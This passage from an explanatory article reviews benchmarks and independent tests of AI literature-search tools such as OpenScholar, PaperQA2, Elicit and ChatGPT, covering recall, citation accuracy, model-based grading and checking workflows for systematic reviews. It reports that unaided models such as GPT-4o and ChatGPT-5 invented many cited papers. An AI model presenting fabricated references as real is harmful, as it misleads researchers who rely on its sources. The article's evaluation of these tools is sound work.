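| OpenScholar's small model | 9.7 | 0% | 6.3 | 0% |

GPT-4o cited on average about one real paper per answer in computer science and about one in every four answers in biomedicine. Nature Asia and the preprint's summary both say that 78–90% of GPT-4o's citations were fabricated, but the preprint's detailed count for biomedicine is 95%.

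OpenScholar's fabrication rate is zero because it can cite only passages it has retrieved. Even a model that picked passages at random would score zero if the database contained only real papers.

The rate therefore doesn't measure the quality of the citations. The small model's citation F1 was 47.9 out of 100 on the computer science questions, which means many of its claims or citations failed the check. Unaided GPT-4o scored 0.1, because most of the papers it cited didn't exist and most of the real ones had abstracts that didn't support its claims.

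These rates are for unaided models from 2024. Agents that search now rarely invent papers, as Jeong's test showed.

### Experts compare OpenScholar with human answers

Asai and colleagues also asked experts whether OpenScholar's answers were better than ones written by people. PhD students and postdoctoral researchers wrote 108 questions in their own fields and answered them using ordinary search tools, without AI. Each answer took 56 minutes on average.

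Sixteen experts then compared these answers with answers from three systems. Twelve of them had also written answers, but nobody judged a question of their own. When two experts judged the same pair, they usually agreed.

| System | Experts preferred the system | Tie | Experts preferred the human | System's answers rated useful | Human answers rated useful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, unaided | 32% | 14% | 54% | 70% | 84% |
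| OpenScholar, small model | 51% | 12% | 37% | 72% | 63% |
| OpenScholar with GPT-4o | 70% | 7% | 23% | 80% | 58% |

The last column is calculated from the differences that Asai and colleagues report. All three comparisons used the same set of human answers, but the share of those answers rated useful fell from 84% when they were shown beside unaided GPT-4o's to 58% beside those from OpenScholar with GPT-4o. Some of this drop may be due to different experts judging different pairs, but it suggests that they rated each answer relative to the one next to it. OpenScholar's 80% probably also depends on the answers shown beside its own.

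OpenScholar's answers were also much longer than the human answers. In the preprint, they were 2.4 times the length with GPT-4o and 2.0 times with the small model. Times Higher Education's *New chatbot ‘outperforms PhDs on literature reviews’* quotes different averages, taken from the *Nature* version, of 1,447 and 706 words, compared with 424 for the human answers. These are 3.4 and 1.7 times the human length.

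To check whether length explained the result, the team had GPT-4o shorten OpenScholar's answers to 50 of the questions. The short versions averaged 333 words, and experts preferred them or called a tie 75% of the time, compared with 77% for the full versions. With 50 questions, the 75% has a margin of error of about 12 points, so the test can't rule out a modest effect of length, but it does show that OpenScholar could do well without writing more than the human experts.

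Experts seem to have preferred OpenScholar mainly because it covered more. In a sample of 59 written explanations, 29% mentioned coverage and only 9% mentioned citations. The experts spent about five minutes on each comparison, barely enough time to read both answers, let alone check a dozen papers. Asai and colleagues acknowledge that the experts may have judged the writing more than the facts.

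Experts may prefer an answer that isn't true, so a preference study needs a separate check for accuracy. Unaided GPT-4o won or tied 46% of its comparisons even though its citation F1 on these questions was 0.7 out of 100.

The human answers also took about an hour each to write. A specialist would spend far longer on a review for publication, and the study didn't compare OpenScholar with such reviews.

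### LitQA2

Multiple-choice questions avoid much of this uncertainty because each has one correct answer. LitQA2, the FutureHouse test on which PaperQA2 could decline to answer, consists of questions about details in biology papers. An invented example in the same style is "How many more words did nursing-home residents recall after drinking tea?" The options might be 0.2, 0.4, 0.9 and "insufficient information".

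The developers also gave the questions to people who had a PhD in biology or a related field or were studying for one. *Language agents achieve superhuman synthesis of scientific knowledge* reports that these people answered 67.7% of all the questions correctly, and 73.8% of those they attempted. For every 100 questions, their results and PaperQA2's come to roughly:

| | Right | Wrong | Declined |
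|---|---|---|---|
| PaperQA2 | 66 | 12 | 22 |
| Biologists | 68 | 24 | 8 |

PaperQA2 gave slightly fewer right answers than the biologists, but half as many wrong ones, because it declined to answer more often. The word "superhuman" in the paper's title depends on this difference in wrong answers. If each wrong answer cancels out a right one, PaperQA2 leads by 54 to 44.

*AstaBench* (Bragg, D'Arcy and colleagues, 2025), a large set of tests from Ai2, reused some of these questions with newer models. It kept the 85 of 199 questions for which Ai2's search index contained the full text of the right paper, and used 75 of them for the main test. A simple general-purpose agent scored 82.7% with GPT-5 and 22.7% with GPT-4o. FutureHouse's own newer agents, Falcon and Crow, scored 74.7% and 72.0%.

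These scores aren't directly comparable with PaperQA2's 66.0%, because PaperQA2 sometimes had no access to the right paper. With only 75 questions, GPT-5's score has a margin of error of nearly nine points, so its lead over Falcon could be due to chance.

It's also unclear how much the search contributed. In a companion test, agents had to find the paper each question was based on and could list up to 30 candidates. With OpenAI's o3, the simple agent found that paper for 57% of the questions, yet it answered 80% of the same questions correctly in the main test. It may have searched more effectively when it needed an answer, found the same fact in another paper, or eliminated the wrong options. Some answers may also have come from o3's training data, since the model came out in 2025 and the questions date from 2024. A run without search would help settle this, but AstaBench doesn't include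 one.

Any fixed test has this problem. As new models are trained on the papers it covers, their scores without retrieval rise and retrieval seems to matter less, even if it matters as much as ever for papers published last month. In one of the clearest tests of a newer model with and without retrieval, Shorten and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 answered about five times as many questions correctly with five retrieved pages as it did from memory.

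### Newer systems on long answers

AstaBench also includes ScholarQA-CS2, which Ai2 developed from the computer science part of ScholarQABench. It has 100 test questions that call for a long answer with citations. A language model scores the coverage and precision of both the answer and its citations, and the final score is the average of these four scores.

| System | Score (of 100) | Cost per question |
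|---|---|---|
| Asta Scholar QA with tables (o3) | 88.7 | $2.93 |
| Asta Scholar QA (Gemini 2.5 Flash) | 87.7 | $0.13 |
| Elicit | 85.5 | |
| SciSpace Deep Review | 84.6 | |
| Simple agent (GPT-5) | 79.8 | $0.37 |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 79.4 | $1.80 |
| Perplexity Sonar Deep Research | 67.3 | $0.42 |
| OpenScholar's small model | 58.0 | $0.004 |
| Simple agent (GPT-4o) | 53.3 | $0.10 |

OpenScholar's small model still scored higher than GPT-4o when both used search, but about 30 points below the leaders. It was also by far the cheapest system in the table. Bragg and colleagues attribute the higher scores of Scholar QA, Elicit and SciSpace to their citations.

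All the systems could search, so the results show what a specialised pipeline adds to the same model, not what retrieval adds. Scholar QA scored 35 points higher than the simple agent with Gemini 2.5 Flash, 8 points higher with Claude Sonnet 4 and 6 points higher with GPT-5. Bragg and colleagues suggest that specialised pipelines may become less valuable if this trend continues. A specialised pipeline can still save money, since Scholar QA with Gemini 2.5 Flash beat the simple agent with GPT-5 at a third of the cost.

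A high score on these reports doesn't mean a system finds most of the literature. In a separate AstaBench test on finding papers, the best agent scored 39.7 out of 100, although Bragg and colleagues deliberately chose difficult searches.

### What happens when a system gets the right papers

Another way to measure the value of retrieval is to improve it and see how much the answers improve. In *DeepScholar-Bench*, Patel, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) did this with 63 computer science papers first posted between April and June 2025. They gave each system a paper's abstract and asked it to write the related work section. The systems could search only arXiv, and only for papers published before that paper. Using recent papers makes it less likely that the models saw the published sections in training.

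A language model listed the essential facts in the paper's original section, then checked how many appeared in the system's version. It also identified the essential references in the original section.

The table shows scores out of 100 for OpenAI Deep Research and the team's own system, DeepScholar-ref, which used GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4. For the last column, the team skipped the search and gave DeepScholar-ref the important references.

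| Measure | OpenAI Deep Research | DeepScholar-ref, own search | DeepScholar-ref, given the right papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons won against the human text on organisation | 86 | 70 | 78 |
| Essential facts included | 39 | 31 | 53 |
| Relevance of sources | 63 | 61 | 68 |
| Important references found | 19 | 15 | 100 |
| Citation counts of sources, relative to the human text | 12 | 1 | 82 |
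| Citations that support a claim | 40 | 94 | 94 |
| Sentences fully supported | 14 | 90 | 83 |
| Overall | 31 | 29 | 78 |

With the right papers, DeepScholar-ref included 53% of the essential facts instead of 31%. The model and the instructions stayed the same, so this is strong evidence that better retrieval improves answers. Replacing the arXiv search with a commercial search service, a realistic improvement, raised the share to 44%, although citation precision fell from 94% to 85%.

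Even with the right papers, the system still missed nearly half of the facts, so retrieval wasn't the only limit. Some of the missing facts may come from references that the judge hadn't classed as important. The model also matters, since giving the right papers to the weaker Llama 4 Scout raised the share of facts included only from 24% to 35%.

The rise in the overall score from 29 to 78 exaggerates the benefit, because giving the system the important references guarantees a score of 100 for finding them. The overall score is also a geometric mean, the seventh root of the product of the seven scores, so one very low score pulls it down sharply.

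The choice of average decides which system comes first. OpenAI Deep Research leads DeepScholar-ref by 31 to 29 on the geometric mean, but DeepScholar-ref leads by 52 to 39 on an ordinary average. DeepScholar-ref's weak point is the citation count of its sources, where it scores about 1. If that score rose to 2, it would lead on the geometric mean too. For someone who cares more about accurate citations than highly cited sources, the separate scores are more useful than the overall one.

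### Researchers vote on SciArena

*SciArena* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) keeps the retrieval fixed and varies the model. A researcher asks a question, the website finds up to 30 relevant passages, and two randomly chosen models write answers from them. The researcher then votes for the better answer, without writing a rubric or a reference answer.

By January 11, 2026, the site had 47 models and more than 20,000 votes. OpenAI's o3 ranked first with a rating of 1151, followed by Claude Opus 4.1 (1126) and GPT-5 (1123). On the usual scale for such ratings, o3 would beat GPT-5 about 54% of the time and GPT-4.1 about 68% of the time. The newer Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 ranked fourth and fifth, but each had only about 200 comparisons. Models released since then may well rank higher.

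SciArena's voters seem to have paid some attention to citations. Answers tended to win more votes when their citations supported their claims, and fewer when the citations were irrelevant or contradictory. In a similar project on general web search, users liked irrelevant citations almost as much as supporting ones. Longer answers also won more votes on SciArena, though the effect was smaller than on other voting sites.

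The votes were fairly consistent. A second expert agreed with the first 82% of the time, and experts who judged the same pair again at least two weeks later repeated their own choice 94% of the time. Voters rejected both answers in only about 3% of comparisons. Researchers who analysed some of the failures found answers that avoided the question, lacked detail or contradicted the papers they cited, even though the models had the relevant passages in their input.

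### How far to trust a model's grades

A language model graded most of the long answers described above, because experts are slow and expensive. Zhao and colleagues tested how well models grade by asking them to predict the researchers' votes on 2,000 pairs of answers. The best judge, o3, was right 65.1% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and about 82% for a second expert.

A judge this weak can still rank systems correctly if its mistakes are random and there are enough questions. Suppose experts would prefer system A to system B on 70% of questions, and the judge agrees with them 65% of the time, whichever system they prefer. The judge will then prefer A on 0.70 × 0.65 + 0.30 × 0.35 = 56% of questions. With 1,000 questions, a 56–44 result is clear. With 100, the margin of error is about ten points, so the test could miss a large real difference.

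Adding more test questions doesn't correct a judge's consistent bias, such as a preference for polished prose. In DeepScholar-Bench, the judge preferred OpenAI Deep Research's organisation to that of the published human section 86% of the time.

Patel and colleagues compared their judge with 11 doctoral students. It agreed with them 71% of the time on organisation, but the published percentages are all multiples of one-seventh, so the sample may have been very small. It agreed with them 66% of the time on which references were important, when chance would give about 50%. It also missed about half of the references the students considered important. The scores for finding important references therefore depend on a rather unreliable list.

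Experts' lists also vary. Asai and colleagues had two experts write separate lists of points for ten questions, then used each list to grade the same four AI answers. The correlation between the two sets of scores was about 0.60, where 1 would be perfect agreement. When the scores also included the general qualities, which don't depend on the lists, the correlation rose to 0.79.

### Rubrics that reward background

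Many of the experts' lists for ScholarQA-CS include background, elaboration or a discussion of challenges, even when the question doesn't require them. Asai and colleagues found that language models are good at producing this material. For example, an unaided model can write a competent paragraph on why memory declines with age without using any trials of caffeine.

This may make retrieval look less useful than it is, because a model gets credit for background it can produce without retrieval. It also puts tools that give short answers at a disadvantage. PaperQA2 scored only 45.6 for correctness, about the same as GPT-4o without retrieval, but its citation F1 was 48.0, compared with 39.5 for OpenScholar with GPT-4o. Developers could raise a system's score by instructing it to add a section on challenges to every answer, whether or not readers want one.

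The experts wrote a first version of their lists without AI, but they also saw answers from four AI systems, including GPT-4o, before they finalised the lists. Some may have added points from those answers.

### Developers who test their own systems

Ai2 helped build OpenScholar and ScholarQABench, then built Scholar QA and AstaBench. FutureHouse built PaperQA2 and LitQA2. Patel and colleagues tested DeepScholar-ref on their own benchmark. In each case, the developers' system did very well on at least one of the main measures.

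A test can favour its developers' own system without cheating, because a team that believes a good answer has many accurate citations will build a system that provides them and a test that rewards them. The developers also publish results that don't favour them. On AstaBench's LitQA2 questions, the simple agent with GPT-5 scored 82.7%, while Ai2's own combined agent scored 70.7%.

A bigger problem is that developers often can't run a rival's system under its normal conditions. Asai and colleagues ran PaperQA2 without the subscription papers its own developers could use. They gave it open PDFs found through OpenScholar's search and Semantic Scholar, and they acknowledge that this may have limited its performance. OpenScholar's published lead of 5.5 over PaperQA2 therefore partly reflects a difference in access to papers.

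OpenScholar had similar trouble in DeepScholar-Bench. Patel and colleagues ran it with Llama 4 Scout and an arXiv search instead of its own collection, and it scored 4 out of 100 overall. It included 28% of the essential facts, more than any other system using that model with the arXiv search, but only 1% of its citations supported their claims. Such a large gap suggests that OpenScholar was poorly suited to the test set-up, and its overall score is probably a poor guide to how it works with its own collection.

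AstaBench reduces this problem by offering every agent the same search tools and papers, with a cut-off date. Bragg and colleagues also worked with Elicit, FutureHouse and SciSpace, where possible, to test their products fairly. But commercial products still search their own collections, so Elicit's score of 85.5 reflects the papers it searches as well as its method. The score is still useful to someone choosing a product to buy, because the collection comes with it. A developer who wants to know which method works best should compare only agents that searched the same papers.

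## Using these tools for a literature review

Librarians and researchers have tested these tools, usually by counting how many of the studies in a finished review a tool can find. These tests are closer to ordinary use than the developers' benchmarks, but they are small and go out of date quickly. Most cover versions available between 2024 and January 2026.

### Elicit and four finished reviews

In *Comparison of Elicit AI and Traditional Literature Searching in Evidence Syntheses*, Lau and Golder (2025) tested the paid Pro version of Elicit on four reviews in February and March 2025. The first was an umbrella review (a review of other reviews) on the harms of vaping to young people. The second was a scoping review, which maps the research that exists, on the cost-effectiveness of schemes to increase physical activity in the UK. The other two came from Cochrane, which publishes systematic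 reviews of healthcare. One was on vasodilators (drugs that widen blood vessels) in fertility treatment, and the other was on breast reconstruction after mastectomy.

Lau and Golder turned each review's topic into one question. Elicit picked the 500 papers it ranked most relevant, then screened them using criteria the researchers had adjusted to match the original review. When Elicit included a study that the review had not, the researchers asked the review's authors whether it qualified.

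| Review | Eligible studies found by either method | In the original review | Included by Elicit | Elicit's recall | Elicit's precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vaping | 58 | 56 | 16 | 28% | 42% |
| Physical activity | 51 | 50 | 13 | 25% | 43% |
| Fertility treatment | 52 | 48 | 36 | 69% | 46% |
| Breast reconstruction | 45 | 41 | 16 | 36% | 36% |

The original reviews included 195 studies in total. Elicit's lists of 500 left out 91 of these, although 76 of the 91 were in Semantic Scholar, the database it searched. The ranking and the cut-off therefore excluded far more studies than gaps in the database did. Elicit's screening then rejected another 34.

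The screening was also less accurate than Elicit advertises. The company reports that its tool correctly includes 94% of papers, but here it kept 70 of the 104 included studies that reached the screening stage (67%). It rejected one breast reconstruction study that met every criterion because the study scored 4.8 and only scores above 4.8 passed. It also accepted nine papers from before 2015 for the physical activity review, despite an explicit date limit. Users can see the reasons for each decision and override it, but they would have to check all 500 rows to catch every mistake.

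Lau and Golder compare Elicit's average precision of 41.8% with 7.6% for the original searches, but Elicit's figure was measured after screening and the other before it. Before screening, about 5.8% of the papers on Elicit's four lists were eligible, so its search was no more precise on average. It was more precise on physical activity and breast reconstruction, where the original searches had returned thousands of records, and less precise on the other two topics.

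Elicit did find 11 eligible studies that the reviews had missed, some of them in journals that the main medical databases don't index. Lau and Golder put the reviews' average recall at 94.5%, but that calculation leaves out any studies that both methods missed. The original reviews had 70 of the 81 eligible studies that Elicit included, or 86%. If those 81 are typical of all eligible studies, the reviews missed about one in seven.

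Elicit has since extended its lists. *Patient-centered access to mental health care at selected life-course stages*, a 2026 scoping review, reports that Elicit ranked up to 1,000 records per search in February and 5,000 in July. The 500-record cut-off probably caused many of the losses in Lau and Golder's test, so the current version may well do better.

Other automated searches averaged 17% recall compared with searches designed by people, according to slides published by the National Academies. Recall ranged from 0% to 97%, so the average is a poor guide to how well any particular tool performs.

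### General assistants

Di Febo, Jeanneret Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative evaluation of artificial intelligence–assisted literature search tools*, compared the free versions of ChatGPT-5, Elicit, Consensus and Scite with PubMed. They asked four questions about a pacemaker treatment for heart failure and took the first ten papers from each search. Three specialists, who didn't know which tool had found each paper, rated 90% of ChatGPT-5's papers and 20% of Scite's as clearly relevant. The other tools fell in between.

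This measures precision in a short list, which matters most to someone new to a topic. It puts PubMed at a disadvantage, because people who search PubMed for a review usually screen hundreds of records instead of taking the first ten.

The team then asked ChatGPT-5 for as many clinical studies as four published systematic reviews had included, 59 in total. It named 25 of the reviews' studies (42%). The specialists rated 18 of the 34 it missed as relevant, and seven of those 34 as key references. ChatGPT-5 also named some relevant studies that the reviews had not included.

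Ten of ChatGPT-5's 59 references (17%) didn't exist. Nine were in its longest list, which had 22 entries on a newer topic, and all ten came after the eleventh entry in a list. Di Febo and colleagues suggest that the model invents references when a user requests more than the literature contains. But the published review on that topic included 22 real studies, so it seems more likely that the model ran out of papers it had found. It invented none when asked for ten at a time. Asking for "every trial you can find, with links" is therefore probably safer than asking for a set number.

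Search has improved these assistants a lot. *Exploring the utility of artificial intelligence (AI) research tools* (Avis, Ball and colleagues, 2026) describes two tests by Haman and Školník. In 2023, they found that two-thirds of the papers ChatGPT listed for a literature review didn't exist, and they recommended against using it for research. Two years later, they repeated the test with ChatGPT's Deep Research feature, found that it identified real and influential papers very well, and strongly recommended it. A list of influential papers can still leave out much of the relevant literature.

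From October 2024 to April 2025, Avis and colleagues piloted three kinds of AI tool on 19 rapid reports for the UK Foreign Office. They found the tools promising in the early stages of a project but of limited use for complex policy questions. They based this mostly on their own impressions, and the tools have changed since.

### The same question on another day

Leon and Kudelka (2026), in *Auditing GenAI Literature Search Workflows*, tested whether students could rely on the papers and references that AI tools give them. They ran four widely available tools sixteen times in total and kept up to 20 records per run. They compared the results with a baseline librarians had built from Scopus, Web of Science and Google Scholar, with each paper's DOI checked. The final set contained 37 studies, so even a perfect list of 20 would have missed some.

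In some runs, the tools answered an ordinary question with a list of papers. These lists were often shorter than requested, contained faulty references and overlapped little with the librarians' results. In other runs, the tools turned the question into a Boolean query, which the researchers then ran in Scopus. More of these runs produced a full list, and more of the records could be traced, probably because Scopus supplied the references instead of the language model.

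Even with Boolean queries, repeated runs gave different sets of papers. Leon and Kudelka conclude that a list can change from run to run even when every entry in it is correct. Anyone who checks only whether the references are real won't notice this.

One likely reason is that the tools wrote a different query each time. If so, reviewers can have the model draft the query once, then correct it and save it. Rerunning the saved query in Scopus should return nearly the same records, plus any added since.

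Di Febo and colleagues found that the wording of the question made no significant difference to how relevant the papers were. But they ran each question only once per tool, so they couldn't separate the effect of wording from ordinary variation between runs. A larger test, described in *The Elephant in the Room* (Nekolaichuk, 2026), may help because it runs every question twice. It compares Undermind with 50 systematic reviews in exercise science, and the analysis was still under way when the conference abstract appeared.

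### Extracting data from papers

After choosing the studies, reviewers copy details such as the number of participants, the dose and the results into a table. Tools can draft this table, and the independent results are better for this task.

In *Using Elicit AI research assistant for data extraction in systematic reviews*, Lagisz, Mizuno and colleagues tested Elicit on papers from seven of their own reviews in ecology and related fields. They wrote an instruction for each detail they wanted, such as the species studied, and revised it up to five times to try to get correct answers for at least seven of eight papers. They succeeded for 70 of 90 details. Accuracy tended to be lower on eight new papers, so an instruction that works on a few papers needs testing on others.

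When colleagues repeated the extraction from their own accounts, 90% of the values matched, but Elicit's supporting quotations matched in only 46% of cases. After Elicit changed its software in May 2025, the team ran everything again, and only 77% of the values matched the first set. Some of the new values may have been corrections, but a review that extracted half its studies before the update and half after could contain differences unrelated to the studies.

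Lagisz and colleagues also found eight errors in the data that people had extracted. They recommend that a person use Elicit as a second reviewer and compare its answers with their own. They didn't test the numbers that a meta-analysis pools, because these are often in tables and figures, which their version of Elicit couldn't read.

In *Data Extractions Using a Large Language Model (Elicit) and Human Reviewers*, Bianchi, Hirt and colleagues found that Elicit's entries for randomised trials matched the human reviewers' entries 21% of the time and contained more information 29% of the time. The other half matched only partly or differed. A partial match may omit something important, such as the finding that caffeine helped only in the morning.

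High scores need to be compared with what a trivial method would achieve. In *Retrieval-to-abstraction LLM-assisted literature synthesis* (Harrison, Hu and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o screened 423 titles of virtual reality trials and got an F1 score of 0.968. But 395 of those titles were eligible, so accepting every title would have scored about 0.966. On a second set, with a lower share of eligible titles, GPT-4o scored 0.939, compared with about 0.892 for accepting everything. Most searches for systematic reviews return mainly irrelevant papers, so neither set is much like a real screening task.

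GPT-4o did better on extraction, with F1 scores of about 0.9 or more for items such as whether a paper reported participants' education. Checking whether a table reports something is easier than copying the right number from it.

### Time saved and time spent checking

Egan, Leak-Smith and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Assisted vs human-only evidence review*, timed two junior researchers who separately reviewed how new technology affects growth and productivity in the UK. One worked without AI, and the other used early 2024 versions of ChatGPT 4, Claude 2, Elicit and Consensus.

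| Phase | Hours without AI | Hours with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Finding papers | 23 | 16 |
| Selecting papers | 10 | 14 |
| Analysing them | 34 | 15 |
| Writing the synthesis | 32.5 | 18.5 |
| Revising the report | 18.25 | 27 |
| Total | 117.75 | 90.5 |

The researcher who used AI took 23% less time overall than the one who didn't. The AI user spent 40 fewer hours finding, analysing and synthesising papers but almost 13 more hours on selection and revision, which offset about a third of that saving. Because only one researcher used each method, some of the difference could be due to the people.

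The two reviews were similar in quality but shared only four references, out of 20 in one and 22 in the other. Both lists looked credible to the researchers' colleagues. A plausible list is therefore weak evidence that a search was thorough, whether or not the search used AI.

Bobrowska, Murton and colleagues, who work for a consultancy, collected 56 studies of time or work saved in *How Much Time Does Artificial Intelligence Really Save in Evidence Synthesis?* Forty-five measured title and abstract screening, and only two measured data extraction. The median time saving was 60% in studies that reported a percentage and about one minute per paper in those that reported hours. At the per-paper rate, AI would save about 107 hours on the 6,308 records in the breast reconstruction review but only about six hours on the 347 in the fertility review.

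Setting up a tool also takes time. Lagisz and colleagues used 16 papers per review to develop and test their instructions, and they note that a typical meta-analysis in their field includes only 23 studies. A team doing one review of that size could extract most of the data by hand in the same time. Setup is more worthwhile for a review with hundreds of studies, or one the team will update regularly.

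Checking an AI tool's output can take as long as doing the work by hand. Wills (2026), a search specialist, considers using AI to translate a query from one database to another in *Comprehensive Systematic and Scoping Review Searches and AI Tools*. Each database has its own symbols and subject labels, so a person would have to look up every label the model suggested and search for any it had left out. Wills expects this to take about as long as translating the query manually.

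### What a systematic review has to report

Readers of a systematic review must be able to judge what the search could have missed. PRISMA, the main reporting standard, requires the full search strategy and a flow diagram showing how many records reviewers found, excluded and kept. Its extension, PRISMA-S, covers searches in more detail. Before running a search, specialists often have a colleague review it for errors using the PRESS checklist.

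Another team can read a Boolean query, notice that it lacks the word "tea", add the word and run it again. With most AI searches, a reader can see the question and the resulting list but not why a particular paper ranked 501st. The company may also have changed the software since the search was run.

Elicit now exports a PRISMA flow diagram and its search strategies with each report. This helps with reporting, but another team repeating the search might still get different papers.

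Cochrane and partner organisations endorse a set of recommendations called RAISE. *Evaluating AI Performance in Systematic Literature Reviews for HEOR* summarises their joint position that reviewers may use AI but remain responsible for the whole review, including the decision to use AI. Reviewers should also supervise the AI and report how they used it. The EPPI Centre, a research group that makes software for systematic reviews, describes RAISE as shared responsibilities, which implies that developers have obligations too. The joint statement calls for clear public information on how each tool works, how well it performs and what its limits are.

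The mental health scoping review mentioned earlier, for example, gives the date of each Elicit search, the number of records ranked and the number that went on to full-text screening. In July, Elicit put forward 20 records but had no full text for ten. A reviewer went through all 20, obtained the full text of six that looked relevant, and found that none met all the criteria. The review also used conventional searches to extend its coverage, citing Lau and Golder's results.

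### Could an AI search replace the conventional one?

The best argument for replacing conventional searches is that they miss studies too. In Lau and Golder's test, Elicit found 11 eligible studies that experienced searchers had missed. Low recall isn't inevitable either. The World Bank's ImpactAI combined two searches and found 88% of the known trials in its own database. If tests showed that a tool had recall of 95% or more across many reviews, it would be hard to justify spending weeks on Boolean queries just because they are easier to report.

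Reviewers can save an AI tool's full list of results, which weakens the objection that its searches aren't reproducible. Other teams couldn't regenerate the list, but they could check every decision made from it. The saved list doesn't show which studies the tool left out, though, and those omissions matter more than reproducibility to someone relying on the review's conclusion.

Independent evidence doesn't yet support replacing conventional literature searches with these tools. Elicit found 39.5% of the eligible studies on average, but its recall ranged from 25% to 69% depending on the topic, so a team couldn't have known in advance how much it would miss. *Automation of Living Clinical Practice Guideline Development*, a scoping review from October 2026, concludes that language models can write search queries but can't yet search or screen studies alone reliably enough for systematic reviews.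 Some of the evidence for this conclusion comes from older models, and newer agents search far more thoroughly, but someone still needs to test them on finished reviews before a team relies on one.

For now, a systematic review should use these tools in addition to conventional searches. According to the University of British Columbia's UBC Wiki, researchers already ask librarians for help using Elicit and Undermind to find a first set of relevant papers, whose wording can then improve the Boolean query. For less demanding work, an AI search can reasonably come first. In *AI Academic Search and the Missing Middle of Literature Discovery*, Tay points out that a student writing a 2,000-word essay needs only a few credible sources on a common topic, which almost any database can supply.

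### How much checking each task needs

| Task | Searches | Test with known papers | What to open | What to record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Getting oriented | One AI tool and a recent review article | Not needed | Papers behind any claim you plan to repeat | Links |
| Narrative review | Two different AI tools, a subject database, and citations of the best papers | About 10 | Every paper you cite | Tools, questions and dates |
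| Systematic review | Boolean searches of several databases, trial registries and citations, with AI tools as an extra | 20 or more | Full text of every study that passes the first screening | Queries, dates, versions, exported lists and reasons for exclusion |
| Clinical decision | Current guidelines and systematic reviews first, then an AI search for newer trials | The guideline's main trials | Every source behind the decision, including any retraction notice | Sources, date and reasoning |

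A narrative review discusses the important work on a topic without claiming to include every study. It can still be sound if it misses a paper, but not if it cites one its author never read. Dementia Researcher's *Using AI for a Literature Review, Without Fake References* (2026) gives the good advice to leave out any paper you can't open.

A clinical decision may depend on only two or three papers, so a clinician can read them all. The greater danger is missing a trial that found harm, so the search should start from guidelines and reviews meant to cover every trial. The clinician also has to judge whether the trial participants resembled the patient.

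You can test a tool in a few minutes by searching for a topic and counting how many papers you already know appear in the results. The test papers should come from the reference list of a thorough review and include obscure ones, because most tools can find the famous papers. Tay recommends small tests like this over general impressions in *Better AI Search Rubrics*.

A tool that finds all ten test papers may still miss many others. With 75% recall, it would find all ten about 6% of the time (0.75¹⁰). Roughly, finding ten out of ten means that recall is probably above 74%, and finding 20 out of 20 means that it is probably above 86%. A poor result is more informative, because a tool that finds only four of ten is clearly unsuitable for a complete search.

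Checking a random sample of citations has similar limits. If one citation in ten is wrong, checking ten gives a 65% chance of finding at least one error, and checking 22 raises that to 90%. A sample can show whether an answer is generally reliable, but any errors outside the sample will remain.

### A worked case

Suppose a researcher is doing a systematic review of whether caffeine improves short-term memory in older adults. All the numbers below are invented.

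1. **Collect known trials.** Two earlier reviews list 20 relevant trials between them. The researcher uses ten to find search terms and sets the other ten aside as a test.
2. **Write the query.** A language model drafts a Boolean query, and a librarian corrects its subject labels. In three databases it returns 900 records, including eight of the ten test trials. The abstracts of the other two don't mention memory. Without the memory requirement, the query returns 2,600 records and all ten trials. This is no longer an independent score, because the researcher changed the query in response to the test.
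3. **Add AI searches.** The researcher puts the question to Elicit and a general research agent, exports both lists and removes duplicates. This leaves 400 records that the databases didn't return.
4. **Screen everything.** Two people screen all 3,000 records. The Boolean searches found 21 eligible trials and the AI tools found 15, with 12 in common, so there are 24 in total. At 30 seconds per record for each person, screening the extra 400 took nearly seven hours and added three trials.
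5. **Estimate what is missing.** The Boolean searches found 12 of the AI tools' 15 trials, or 80%. If they found 80% of all eligible trials, there are about 21 / 0.8 = 26, and two are still missing. The true number is probably higher, because both methods tend to find the same prominent trials.
6. **Search for the rest.** Following citations and searching trial registries turns up three more, including one that posted its results in a registry but never appeared in a journal. The total is now 27. None has been retracted.
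7. **Extract the data.** One person records ten details from each trial, and Elicit does the same. If they agree on 90% of the 270 values, the researcher has 27 disagreements to settle by opening the papers. A second person also extracts the memory scores by hand, because the pooled result depends on them and two matching answers can both be wrong.

The methods section could describe the AI searches like this: "On 1 December 2026 we asked Elicit and a general research agent whether caffeine improves short-term memory in adults over 65. Two reviewers screened all 400 records that these tools found and our database searches did not. Three of the 27 included trials came only from the AI searches. The supplement contains the exact questions, the software versions and both exported lists."
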